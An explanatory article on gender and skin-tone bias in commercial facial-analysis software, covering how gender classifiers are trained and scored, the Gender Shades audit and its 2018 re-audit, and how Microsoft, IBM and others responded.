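# Gender bias in commercial facial-analysis systems and the part played by training data

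## How face software learns, and how its errors are counted

Facial-analysis software infers things from an image of a face, such as the face's position in the picture or the person's apparent gender or age. Microsoft, IBM and other companies have sold it as an online service that returns a label for each photograph a customer sends in. Audits since 2018 have found that several of these products made more errors on women than on men, and the most errors on women with darker skin. The common explanation is that developers trained the software on too few pictures of women, and very few of dark-skinned women. Judging that explanation requires knowing how the software learns from pictures and what the auditors counted as an error.

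### Four tasks and their errors

Almost any system starts with face detection. The software draws a box round each face in a picture, and it errs when it misses a face or boxes something else. Gender classification labels a detected face "female" or "male", and it errs when the label is wrong. Age estimation returns a number of years, so its error is the difference between that number and the person's actual age.

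Face matching, commonly known as face recognition, checks whether two images show the same person. In verification, the system compares one image with one other, as when a phone checks that its user is its owner. In identification, it compares one image with a whole database, as when police search a collection of mugshots. The system makes a false match when it treats images of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to match two images of one person.

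These errors are not interchangeable. A classifier that labels a woman "male" has not mistaken her for someone else, and her phone may still recognise her and unlock. Newspapers covering the first audits mostly reported errors in gender classification as errors in face recognition, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by teams at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face software for more than two decades, used one name for all its face tests until July 2023 and now runs separate programmes for recognition and face analysis.

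However, the tasks share some parts. Ranjan, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Unconstrained Age Estimation With Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built an age estimator on a network they had trained to identify people. A weakness that comes from the training data for one task can therefore carry over to another.

### Training a gender classifier

A developer starts with a large set of face images, each of which somebody has labelled "female" or "male". A detector crops each image to the face, and the program usually rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes always fall in the same place. The crop then goes into a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network turns the crop into a list of numbers that summarises the face. ArcFace, a matching network that researchers often use, takes an image of 112 by 112 pixels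 and produces 512 numbers. A matching system measures how similar two such lists are. A gender classifier adds a step that condenses the list into a single score between 0 and 1.

At first the scores are useless. Training improves them by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If 1 stands for female, a woman's face with a score of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The training program adds up the loss over a batch of images, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the total, adjusts all the weights accordingly and goes on to the next batch. After many passes through the dataset, the developer freezes the weights and releases the product.

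To turn the score into a label, somebody sets a threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2015) reports a NIST test in which 0 meant certainty that the person was male, 1 meant certainty that the person was female, and the threshold was about 0.5. An operator can change the threshold. For example, a system that controls entry to a women's changing room might be allowed to let through only 1% of men. With a threshold strict enough to meet that limit, the most accurate algorithm in the test rejected 10% of women as male, and the worst rejected 31%.

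The gender gap, the difference between a system's error rates for women and for men, depends partly on the threshold. Lowering it would reduce errors for women and increase them for men, without any retraining. The threshold also matters in matching, where operators commonly use the same one for everybody even though different groups reach the same false match rate at different thresholds.

### Why the make-up of the data could matter

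Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, and in that average each group has a weight equal to its share of the images:

average loss = sum over groups of (share of data × average loss in the group)

A classifier's overall error rate is an average weighted by each group's share of the images. If a group forms 4% of the images and the classifier gets 30% of that group wrong, the group contributes 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 percentage points to the overall error. If the error on everybody else is 1%, the total is about 2.2%, and a developer who looks only at the total sees a product that is right almost 98% of the time. A change to the weights that cut the small group's error from 30% to 20% but raised everyone else's from 1% to 1.5% would take 0.4 points off the total and add 0.48. The average would get slightly worse, so training will tend not to make the change. If the two groups were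 the same size, the same change would lower the total by 4.75 points.

This simple case for blaming skewed data assumes that the network must trade one group off against another. A large modern network often doesn't have to, because it has enough weights to fit every training image, including those of the 4%. The loss then falls close to zero in every group, so counting the small group's loss double changes little. Any gap appears only on new faces, and its size depends on how well the network generalises to each group.

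In a set of 100,000 images, the small group has 4,000. Whether that is enough depends on how far the patterns in the other 96,000 also hold for that group. *Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012) suggests that the features that best tell White faces apart may differ from those that best tell Black faces apart, so a system trained mostly on White faces may discard information it needs to tell Black faces apart. If the useful features are largely the same, the shortage may hardly matter. The number of images alone cannot show which is true, which is why the experiments on training data are so important in the dispute.

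People usually use "composition" to mean the number of images per group, and call a dataset balanced when those numbers are equal. These counts don't measure how varied the images are. For example, 4,000 photographs of 200 women, all taken in one studio, offer far less variety than single snapshots of 4,000 women.

Labels are also part of a training set's composition. If annotators tend to mark short-haired women as men, the network will learn to do the same, and the mistake will count as correct on a test set labeled by the same annotators. (The two-label scheme is disputed because it has no place for non-binary people.) Attributes that occur together can also cause errors. If nearly every woman in the training set wears lipstick, a network can reach a low loss by relying on lipstick, and it will then do badly on women who wear none. Adding more pictures of women in lipstick would balance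 the numbers of women and men without fixing this problem.

### Skewed training sets and skewed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images, kept apart from the training data, that developers use to measure error. Like training data, it can contain too few images of some groups. A benchmark skewed in this way hides errors on those groups, whether or not skewed training data caused them.

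The best-known case is *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, which Gary Huang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts published in 2007 for research on face verification. It holds 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, mostly famous, gathered from the web. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit that brought the subject to public notice, cites an estimate by Han and Jain that the set is 77.5% male and 83.5% White. NIST's count of 10,256 male images and 2,977 female ones gives the same share of men. Some of the skew may come from how the pictures were collected. A picture could enter the set only if an automatic face detector had found the face, so any group on which the detector did poorly would have had more of its pictures left out.

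A gender classifier with an error rate of 2% on men and 10% on women would have an overall error rate of 3.8% on this benchmark and 6% on one with equal numbers of men and women. Neither overall figure shows that the error rate is five times as high for women, but the first makes the product look better. Researchers usually published only the overall figure. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that the 97.35% accuracy reported for a well-known 2014 matching system on this benchmark came with no breakdown by race or gender. NIST also gave only overall accuracy when it ran gender classifiers on the same images.

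The measured accuracy of face matching also depends on which different people the test pairs up. Random pairing produces many pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as a man and a woman of different ethnic backgrounds. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012) found in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* that measured accuracy differed substantially with the racial make-up of the non-matching pairs.

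*Labeled Faces in the Wild* now carries a warning on its home page that it has relatively few women, very few children and hardly anyone over 80, that many ethnicities barely appear or are missing, and that nobody should use it to vet commercial software. A skewed benchmark can still harm the product indirectly, because developers keep the version that scores best, and on this set an improvement for men counts more than three times as much as the same improvement for women.

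### What testers knew before 2018

Researchers knew before 2018 that face software did worse on women. In 2002, a NIST test of commercial matching systems on roughly 120,000 images found women harder to recognise than men. Klare and colleagues later tried to find out why by running six matching algorithms on 102,942 mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office. Three were commercial products, which they could test but not retrain. Two used fixed, hand-designed descriptions of the face and involved no training. The sixth was their own, and they could train it on any mix of people they chose.

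All three products did worse on women. At a threshold where 0.1% of comparisons between different people produced a false match, the best product recognised 94.4% of men and 89.5% of women. The gap was even wider for the two untrained algorithms, which a shortage of women in training data cannot explain. Training on women alone did not help the trainable algorithm either. It recognised 86.2% of men and 73.0% of women after training on 4,000 of each, but 71.5% of women after training only on women. Training only on Black faces, however, raised accuracy on Black faces by nearly two percentage points over racially balanced training, under which accuracy was still lower for Black faces than for White faces.

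Klare and colleagues concluded that women are inherently harder to recognise, and suggested makeup as one reason, since pictures of the same woman differed more from each other than pictures of the same man. Their experiment shows that these mugshots were harder for these algorithms, but not that the difficulty is inherent. The hand-designed descriptions may have suited men's faces better for reasons nobody checked. The trainable algorithm also predates the large networks used since, and its task was matching faces. Even so, the study is early, direct evidence that equal numbers of women and men need not produce equal accuracy.

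The main early evidence on gender classification is the 2015 NIST test. Ngan and Grother ran nine algorithms from six organisations on 951,766 visa photographs and mugshots. The images were almost evenly split between women and men, so errors on women counted about as much as errors on men in the overall score. Every algorithm was less accurate on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The best one, from the Japanese company NEC, labelled 95.6% of women and 97.5% of men correctly.

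The testers also broke the results down by age on a subset of about 243,000 visa photographs, and found larger differences than the averages over all women had shown. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for NEC's best algorithm and for one from the German company Cognitec.

| Age | NEC, women | NEC, men | Cognitec, women | Cognitec, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
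| 51–60 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 99.5 |
| 71–80 | 84.1 | 97.0 | 59.3 | 99.5 |

The gap nearly disappeared for women in their twenties, and two of the other algorithms did better on them than on men of the same age. For women in their seventies, Cognitec's algorithm was not much better than chance. Much of the gender gap in this test came from errors on older women. Most of the algorithms did worst on people from Taiwan and Japan, and there they mistook men for women more often than the reverse. Ngan and Grother mention hairstyles and sparse facial hair as possible reasons but call these conjectures, and they say the test does not determine causes. They had no access to the developers' training data. Their figures also exclude images for which an algorithm returned no answer, about 15% of the images for one participant.

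### Skin tone and the Fitzpatrick scale

NIST had no record of skin tone or ethnicity for the visa photographs, so it used country of citizenship instead. None of the countries it compared was in Africa or the Caribbean. Klare and colleagues had race labels but reported race and gender separately. To test how the software performed on women with darker skin, the 2018 auditors sorted faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (deeply pigmented, never burns). They called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker.

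The Fitzpatrick scale was an odd fit for classifying faces in photographs, because it relies on questions about how a person's skin burns in the sun, which a photograph doesn't show. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with white skin, according to *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021). Types V and VI came later, and the scale still separates light skins more finely than dark ones.

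In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the facial skin of 345 volunteers with a calibrated instrument, asked them for their Fitzpatrick type and compared the readings with photographs from many cameras. The lightness of the same person's face varied between photographs by 38 or 39 units on average, three times the difference between the average Black and the average White volunteer. Self-reported Fitzpatrick type predicted measured lightness less well than self-reported race did. The researchers advise against using the Fitzpatrick scale to test face software, and argue that a rating somebody makes from a photograph is not a Fitzpatrick type.

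When an audit sorts faces into "lighter" and "darker", random mistakes mix the two groups and usually shrink the measured difference between them, so a very large difference is unlikely to be an accident of poor ratings. But raters also respond to features other than colour, so a gap between the groups may partly reflect face shape, hair or other differences between the people pictured, and does not show that skin tone itself is the cause.

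Google has promoted a ten-shade alternative, the Monk scale, which distinguishes more dark tones. People still assign the ratings by looking at pictures. Cook (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, warns that such ratings are affected by the biases of human perception and vary with the camera and the lighting.

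## The 2018 Gender Shades audit of Microsoft, IBM and Face++

Joy Buolamwini, a dark-skinned graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software missed her face until she put on a white mask. She then tried her profile picture on the public demonstrations of several facial-analysis products. Buolamwini recounts on the project's website that two detected no face and two labelled her male. To find out whether the problem was specific to her face, she tested four gender classifiers on a large group of people for her 2017 master's thesis. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, developed the work into *Gender Shades*, which was published in February 2018 and covers the three classifiers that were commercial products.

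### A benchmark made of parliamentarians

Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women to answer the question. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Members of parliament are public figures, and governments post their portraits online under permissive licences. Most research sets use celebrities, who are under pressure to meet beauty standards and so look less like the general public.

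The auditors wanted parliaments that had many women and together covered both ends of the range of skin colour. In May 2017 women made up 61% of Rwanda's parliament, the highest share of any national parliament, and between 42% and 48% of the other five. The Nordic countries supplied most of the lighter-skinned members and the African countries nearly all of the darker-skinned ones. Choosing countries at opposite ends of the scale also left fewer people in the middle, where raters would struggle to choose between "lighter" and "darker".

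For Buolamwini's thesis, one research assistant without dermatological training rated the skin type in every portrait, using a guide from a skin cancer website. For the 2018 paper, three annotators, including both authors, labelled the portraits again, and Helen Raynham, a surgical dermatologist, made the final decision. All of them worked from photographs, so the labels are ratings of appearance, not true Fitzpatrick types.

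Combining skin types I to III and types IV to VI makes small rating mistakes matter less. A one-step mistake changes a person's group only if it is between types III and IV, and just 217 of the 1,270 members had one of those types in the first round.

The annotators decided each member's gender from the name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the look of the photograph.

### Who was in the older benchmarks

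Buolamwini and Gebru also rated the people in two benchmarks already in use, IJB-A and Adience. The table gives each group's percentage of the people in each set.

| Group | Pilot Parliaments | IJB-A | Adience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Darker men | 25.0 | 16.0 | 6.4 |
| Lighter women | 23.3 | 20.2 | 44.6 |
| Lighter men | 30.3 | 59.4 | 41.6 |
| People rated | 1,270 | 500 | 2,194 |

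IJB-A is a face-recognition benchmark that NIST released in 2015. Its makers aimed for geographic diversity and chose the images without a face detector, a filter that may have skewed *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. The set was still 79.6% lighter-skinned and about three quarters male, and only 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women. Everyone in it is a public figure, and Buolamwini's thesis links the shortage of women in the set to their underrepresentation among public figures. In January 2017, for example, women led 11 of the world's 193 governments.

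Adience, released in 2014 for testing gender and age classification, consists of photos that people had uploaded to Flickr. Its makers balanced it by gender, and 52% of the people in it are women, but 86.2% of the people in it have lighter skin. Similarly, IJB-A was designed for geographic diversity but did not have a balance of women and men.

These percentages are rougher than those for the parliaments because a single author rated one picture of each person. (A caption in the paper also gives IJB-A's 4.4% as Adience's by mistake.) But the skew is far too large for rating mistakes to explain, and it would have changed the error rate a developer measured. IBM's classifier got 12.1% of the parliamentarians wrong. With the same error rate for each of the four groups, it would have got only about 5% wrong on a set with IJB-A's composition.

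### Error rates for the four groups

Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM because both had a large share of the facial-analysis market. They could not include Google, which had no public gender classifier at the time. They added Face++, from a Chinese company, because earlier research had found that face-matching systems from East Asia and from Western countries each tended to do better on faces from their own region. The benchmark includes no members of Asian parliaments, so the audit could not check whether Face++ did better on Asian faces.

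In April and May 2017 the auditors submitted the portraits to each service as a customer would, with the default settings. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service labelled with the wrong gender.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 (probably 9.8) | 0.8 | 10.0 |
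| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

All three systems had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. IBM and Face++ misclassified the gender of more than one in three of them, when random guessing would get half wrong. No system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but between 61.0% and 72.4% of each system's errors. Lighter-skinned men made up 30.3% of the benchmark and at most 2.4% of any system's errors.

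Averages over all women, or over everyone with darker skin, hide much of the variation in error rates. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, a gap of 8.1 percentage points. But its error rate for lighter-skinned women was slightly lower than its rate for men overall, while its rate for darker-skinned women was twelve times that for lighter-skinned women. The audit revealed this difference by dividing results into four groups by gender and skin type. NIST's 2015 test could not have found it because the test lacked skin labels.

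The three products also failed in different ways. Face++ had its lowest error rate on darker men, at 0.7%, although the difference from lighter men is meaningless, at about two errors among 318 men against three among 385. Its error rate on darker women was 34.5%. A general difficulty with dark skin should have raised the rate for darker men too, whereas a bias towards classifying darker faces as male would produce this result. In that case, a different threshold for darker faces might have removed part of the gap without new training data, but with more errors on darker men.

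IBM's classifier also misclassified 12.0% of darker-skinned men. Whichever label it favoured, it was worse at telling women from men among darker-skinned people than among lighter-skinned people, and changing its decision threshold would only have shifted errors from one sex to the other.

Customers could not try either remedy properly, because none of the three services let them change the threshold. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. IBM's customers could at least have used this score to set aside doubtful cases.

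### What the published error rate measures

Buolamwini and Gebru call their main measure positive predictive value (PPV) and define the error rate as 1 minus PPV. In statistics, the PPV of the label "female" ordinarily means the share of faces labelled "female" that belong to women. Almost everyone has instead read the results as the share of women whom the system labels correctly. The difference could matter a good deal, because a system that rarely applies the label "female" can have an excellent PPV for that label and still mislabel most women.

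The Face++ results show which quantity the paper reports. Its error rates are 21.3% for women, 0.7% for men and 10.0% overall, on a benchmark with 566 women and 704 men. If the first two figures are the shares of women and men whom Face++ mislabelled, then:

errors = 0.213 × 566 + 0.007 × 704 ≈ 121 + 5 = 126

The column headed PPV is commonly, and correctly, read as the share of each group that the system classified correctly. On this reading, Face++ made about 126 errors on 1,270 faces, or 9.9%, which fits the reported total. If the figures were based on true PPVs, it would have made about 156 errors, or 12.3%. The thesis, which has plainer headings, shows that Face++ labelled 21.38% of women male and 0.88% of men female.

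The paper appears to have swapped the headings for true positive rate and positive predictive value (PPV). It lists 98.9% as Face++'s true positive rate, which should be the share of women labelled correctly. In the counts above, Face++ labelled 445 women and 5 men "female", so 98.9% (445 out of 450) is the share of "female" labels that were correct, which is the PPV. The figures for Microsoft and IBM follow the same pattern.

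The same kind of arithmetic casts doubt on one number in the main table, the 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter women. The paper gives Face++ an error rate of 4.7% on all 681 lighter members, or about 32 people. About 3 of those were men, which leaves 29 of roughly 296 women, or 9.8%. The thesis gives 9.9%. The 6.0% is probably a misprint, and Face++ misclassified lighter women more often than most accounts of the audit suggest.

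The error rates also leave out people for whom a service returned no label, so they don't count missed faces, the problem that first drew Buolamwini to the subject. In the thesis, Face++ has an error rate of 28.21% on the 45 women in the Rwandan parliament. No whole number of women out of 45 gives that percentage, but 11 out of 39 does, so six women apparently got no label.

### The South African portraits as a control

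The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Since 86% of the African members had darker skin and 97% of the European members had lighter skin, worse photographs alone might have produced the difference between the two groups.

To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. Its portraits had about the same resolution as the European ones and the most consistent pose and lighting of all six countries. Its parliament also had the widest spread of skin types, with 346 darker and 91 lighter members. If differences between the countries' photographs had caused the results, the gap should have been much smaller among people photographed for the same parliament. The table gives the South African error rates in per cent.

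| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 36.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IBM | 33.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The error rates for darker women in this parliament are within about three percentage points of those for darker women in the whole benchmark. Microsoft's system misclassified only darker women in this parliament. This is good evidence that differences between the countries' photographs did not cause the high error rates on darker women.

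For darker men, however, Microsoft's error rate falls from 6.0% to zero and IBM's from 12.0% to 5.7% when only the South African portraits are counted. Most of the errors on darker men therefore came from outside South Africa, and almost all the darker men in that group were members of the Rwandan or Senegalese parliament. Portraits from those two countries varied more in pose and lighting. Poor photographs may well explain many of the errors on men, but something else about those two parliaments could also explain them.

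The control is incomplete because it holds the photographic set-up roughly constant, and one set-up can suit some skin better than other skin. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better, so a darker member's photograph may lose detail in the same studio where a lighter colleague's does not. They conclude that picture quality does not appear to confound their findings. Near-perfect results on South Africa's darker men partly support this conclusion, since underexposure should affect both sexes. However, a system that tends to answer "male" when an image shows little detail could still classify underexposed men correctly.

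The South African subset also had only about 27 lighter women. A system with a true error rate of up to about 10% could plausibly make no errors on 27 people, so the zeros in that column are weaker evidence than they look. Even 10% would be far below the rates for darker women.

Nor could any choice of country separate skin colour from hairstyle, face shape, makeup and age.

### What the audit could infer about training data

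The auditors saw only the pictures they submitted and the labels the classifiers returned. None of the three companies' documentation identified the classifiers' training data or reported accuracy on an existing gender benchmark. An audit of this kind can show that a product fails on a group, but not whether the cause is too few pictures of that group, badly labelled pictures, an unsuitable threshold or a network that would have failed on balanced data as well.

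Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that "darker skin alone may not be fully responsible for misclassification", and suggested that it may go together with face shapes or "gender display norms" that were rarer in the training data. Gender display means the hair, accessories and other visible signs by which people present themselves as women or men. In her thesis, Buolamwini gives the example of a model that has learned to associate short hair with men and so mislabels women in places where they customarily wear their hair short. On this account, adding more pictures of darker women would help only if the pictures included such women. This explanation is still a guess, because neither author had seen the datasets.

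The thesis contains a better clue, which the 2018 paper left out. The fourth classifier was a free research model that its makers had trained on Adience, so its training data was known. It mislabelled 36.8% of darker women, 27.3% of darker men, 31.3% of lighter women and 0.3% of lighter men. One would expect high error rates on darker faces of both sexes from a training set that was 86% lighter-skinned, but not on lighter women, who were the largest group in Adience, slightly ahead of lighter men.

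The model labelled 30.6% of the women in the European parliaments male and none of the men female, so it was evidently biased towards "male" for European politicians. This may be because politicians in official portraits look different from people in Flickr snapshots, in ways that make the women look more like the men in the training pictures. The threshold may also have contributed. The gap appeared even though the training data contained equal numbers of women and men, and Buolamwini concluded that representation in training "may not be the only factor". This was one fairly basic network, far weaker than the commercial systems on most of the benchmark, so its failures may not resemble theirs. Still, the result is evidence that a gender gap can arise without a shortage of women's pictures.

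Later authors have often credited the audit with more than it found. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes the datasets used to train the audited classifiers as overwhelmingly lighter-skinned. That is true of IJB-A and Adience, but Buolamwini and Gebru examined those as benchmarks, and the audit does not connect either one to the training of a commercial product. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, calls the failure on darker-skinned women "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices". Unbalanced training data is a reasonable explanation, but the audit offers it only as a hypothesis.

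*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) makes a different mistake by saying the auditors conjectured that a classifier's performance changes when gender and skin colour change and everything else stays the same. Their remark about face shape and gender display suggests otherwise, since it allows that skin colour by itself might have little effect. Settling the question requires experiments that change one feature of a face at a time, which researchers have since carried out for skin tone and hair.

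### Sample size, portraits and labels

The benchmark included about 271 darker-skinned women. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 16% to 26% for Microsoft's error rate of 20.8%, and roughly 29% to 40% for IBM's 34.7%. The gap between these rates and those for lighter-skinned men is too large to be explained by chance. IBM's slightly higher error rate than Face++ on darker-skinned women (34.7% against 34.5%) could easily be due to chance, since the difference amounts to less than one person.

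Ratios of error rates are much less stable. According to Buolamwini's thesis, the four classifiers misclassified darker women 32 to 136 times as often as lighter men. Three of the four misclassified only one lighter man, so a second mistake would have halved the ratio.

Some results also changed between the thesis and the paper. Error rates for darker women changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for any product, even though the skin labels had been revised. Microsoft's error rate for darker men, however, rose from 1.7% to 6.0%. The revised labels can't fully explain this increase, because the error rate for all men, which doesn't depend on skin labels, also rose, from 0.9% to 2.6%. The paper does not explain these changes.

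The audit's subjects were members of parliament, who are not a random sample of any population. Of the 271 darker women, about 154 sat in South Africa's parliament, 64 in Senegal's, 45 in Rwanda's and only 8 in the three European ones. The headline result is therefore almost entirely about African women politicians, and the products might have performed differently on dark-skinned women in India, Brazil or the Caribbean. The audit also did not break down its results by age, which had made a large difference to women's error rates in NIST's 2015 test. If the darker women were older or younger than the lighter women, age could account for some of the difference in their error rates. Buolamwini estimated in the thesis that a benchmark with 500 people in each combination of eight age groups, four skin-type groups and two sexes would need 32,000 people.

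The portraits were easy to analyze because most members faced the camera under steady light with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru chose such pictures deliberately to minimize the effects of pose and lighting. They expected error rates to be higher on everyday photographs, which seems likely, but they did not test this. Even if overall error were higher, the gap between groups would not necessarily be larger.

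The gender labels record how the annotators perceived each person, and they had only two labels to choose from because the products offered only two. The companies did not document whether their classifiers were meant to detect sex or gender identity. Labeling by perception probably made little difference to the error rates for most members of parliament, whose names and titles are public. The audit does not show how the products treated transgender or non-binary people.

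The results describe three products as they stood in the spring of 2017, and all three companies later released versions with much lower error rates on darker women. The original figures have become difficult to check. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explains that the organisation no longer distributes the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. The League announced that it would release the services' original responses instead. IBM researchers had already gathered their own portraits from the same six parliaments for *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) and sorted them by hand into dark-skinned and light-skinned.

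## How the companies responded, and the second audit

On 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the results became public, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the companies' names left out. Computer security researchers follow a similar procedure when they privately warn a software maker of a flaw before publishing it. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, repeated the test on all three companies and added two others.

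### What IBM and Microsoft changed

Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, described the company's new classifier in MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, a news article from February 2018. IBM had trained it on half a million images "with balanced types", which Puri did not explain, and had switched to a different neural network. He said IBM had worked on the model for roughly eight to nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the audit. If he was right, IBM started in about May or June 2017, half a year before it received the paper.

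In June 2018, two IBM researchers reported a "nearly ten-fold decrease in error-rate" but did not give the underlying error rates (Mojsilovic and Smith, 2018, *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset*). They also named the lack of diverse training data as one of the biggest causes of bias in facial analysis.

Microsoft announced its own update on 26 June. The company said its engineers had expanded and revised their training and benchmark datasets and had started collecting new training images, with particular attention to skin tone, gender and age. They had also improved the classifier, though Microsoft did not explain how in the announcement. Microsoft reported that error rates had fallen by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin and by a factor of nine for women.

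Microsoft also left out the error rates, so customers could not tell from the announcement how many errors remained. A twentyfold reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 1% or from 2% to 0.1%. Nor did the company publish how many images it had added or the error rate after each of the three changes. It still attributed the original problem to data, saying that AI is "only as good as the data used to train" it. It added that the training images need variety in hairstyle, jewellery and eyewear as well as skin tone, which is close to Buolamwini and Gebru's suggestion about gender display.

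Face++ was the least forthcoming of the three. Raji and Buolamwini looked for public statements from every company they tested, but only in English, so they would have missed anything that Face++ told the Chinese press.

### The same portraits, fifteen months later

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested all five services on 21 August 2018. They used the same 1,270 parliamentary portraits and procedure as the first audit, taking whichever label had the higher score and ignoring faces that a service failed to detect. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its Rekognition service to police forces, and the smaller company Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

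The table gives the percentage of each group that each service labelled with the wrong gender, with the 2017 figure before the arrow. The 9.8% for Face++ on lighter women is recalculated, because the printed 6.0% is probably a misprint.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.0 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 6.3 → 0.5 |
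| Face++ | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 9.8 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 10.0 → 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 4.4 |
| Amazon (2018 only) | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Kairos (2018 only) | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Error rates for darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the first audit. Microsoft mislabelled 4 of about 271 darker women, down from 56, and Face++ mislabelled 11, down from about 93. Microsoft's published ratios are fairly consistent with these results. Its error rate fell by a factor of about 14 for darker women, 18 for darker men and 12 for all women, although the figure for darker men is based on a single remaining error.

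IBM made less progress. It still mislabelled 46 darker women, about half as many as before, while its errors on darker men dropped from about 38 to 2. Darker women therefore accounted for 82% of IBM's remaining errors, up from 61% in 2017.

Amazon and Kairos had error rates much like those the other three companies had in 2017. Both labelled every lighter man correctly. Amazon made about 110 errors, of which 85 were on darker women, 21 on lighter women and 4 on darker men.

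Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming companies made them act. Each had a reason to avoid lagging behind its competitors, and Microsoft and Face++ released their updates a day apart, which fits this account. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so either company might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini accept that their data cannot rule this out. IBM's timetable, as Puri described it, also suggests that some of the work would have gone ahead anyway. The audit probably sped up the improvements and directed them at darker-skinned women, but five companies and one date are too little evidence to tell by how much.

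### Why IBM's figure was five times lower

IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own re-creation of the parliamentary benchmark, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The "nearly ten-fold" improvement probably comes from IBM's figure, since the earlier error rate of 34.7% is almost exactly ten times 3.46%. By the re-audit's figure, the error rate only fell by about half.

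Raji and Buolamwini traced the difference to the treatment of doubtful cases. IBM counted only labels to which its classifier gave a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every label. Both error rates can be correct for the same software. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier labels 271 women and gets 46 wrong. If 41 of the wrong labels and 85 of the correct ones score below 99%, IBM's method leaves 145 women and 5 errors:

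all labels: 46 / 271 = 17.0%

labels above 99% confidence only: 5 / 145 = 3.4%

In this example, the calculation excludes 126 of the women. The lower error rate applies only if a customer is willing to leave doubtful cases unlabelled, and that customer needs to know how many people in each group will go without a label. Customers who want a label for everyone get the 17% error rate. In the first audit, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker women, so a strict cut-off would probably have excluded them more often than any other group.

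IBM used different portrait files from the auditors and ran its test months earlier, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the cut-off could account for most of the discrepancy.

### Amazon's objections

According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), Buolamwini emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, in the summer of 2018. Amazon replied publicly in January 2019, just after the paper appeared. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, called the research misleading and complained that the researchers had not accepted Amazon's offers to collaborate.

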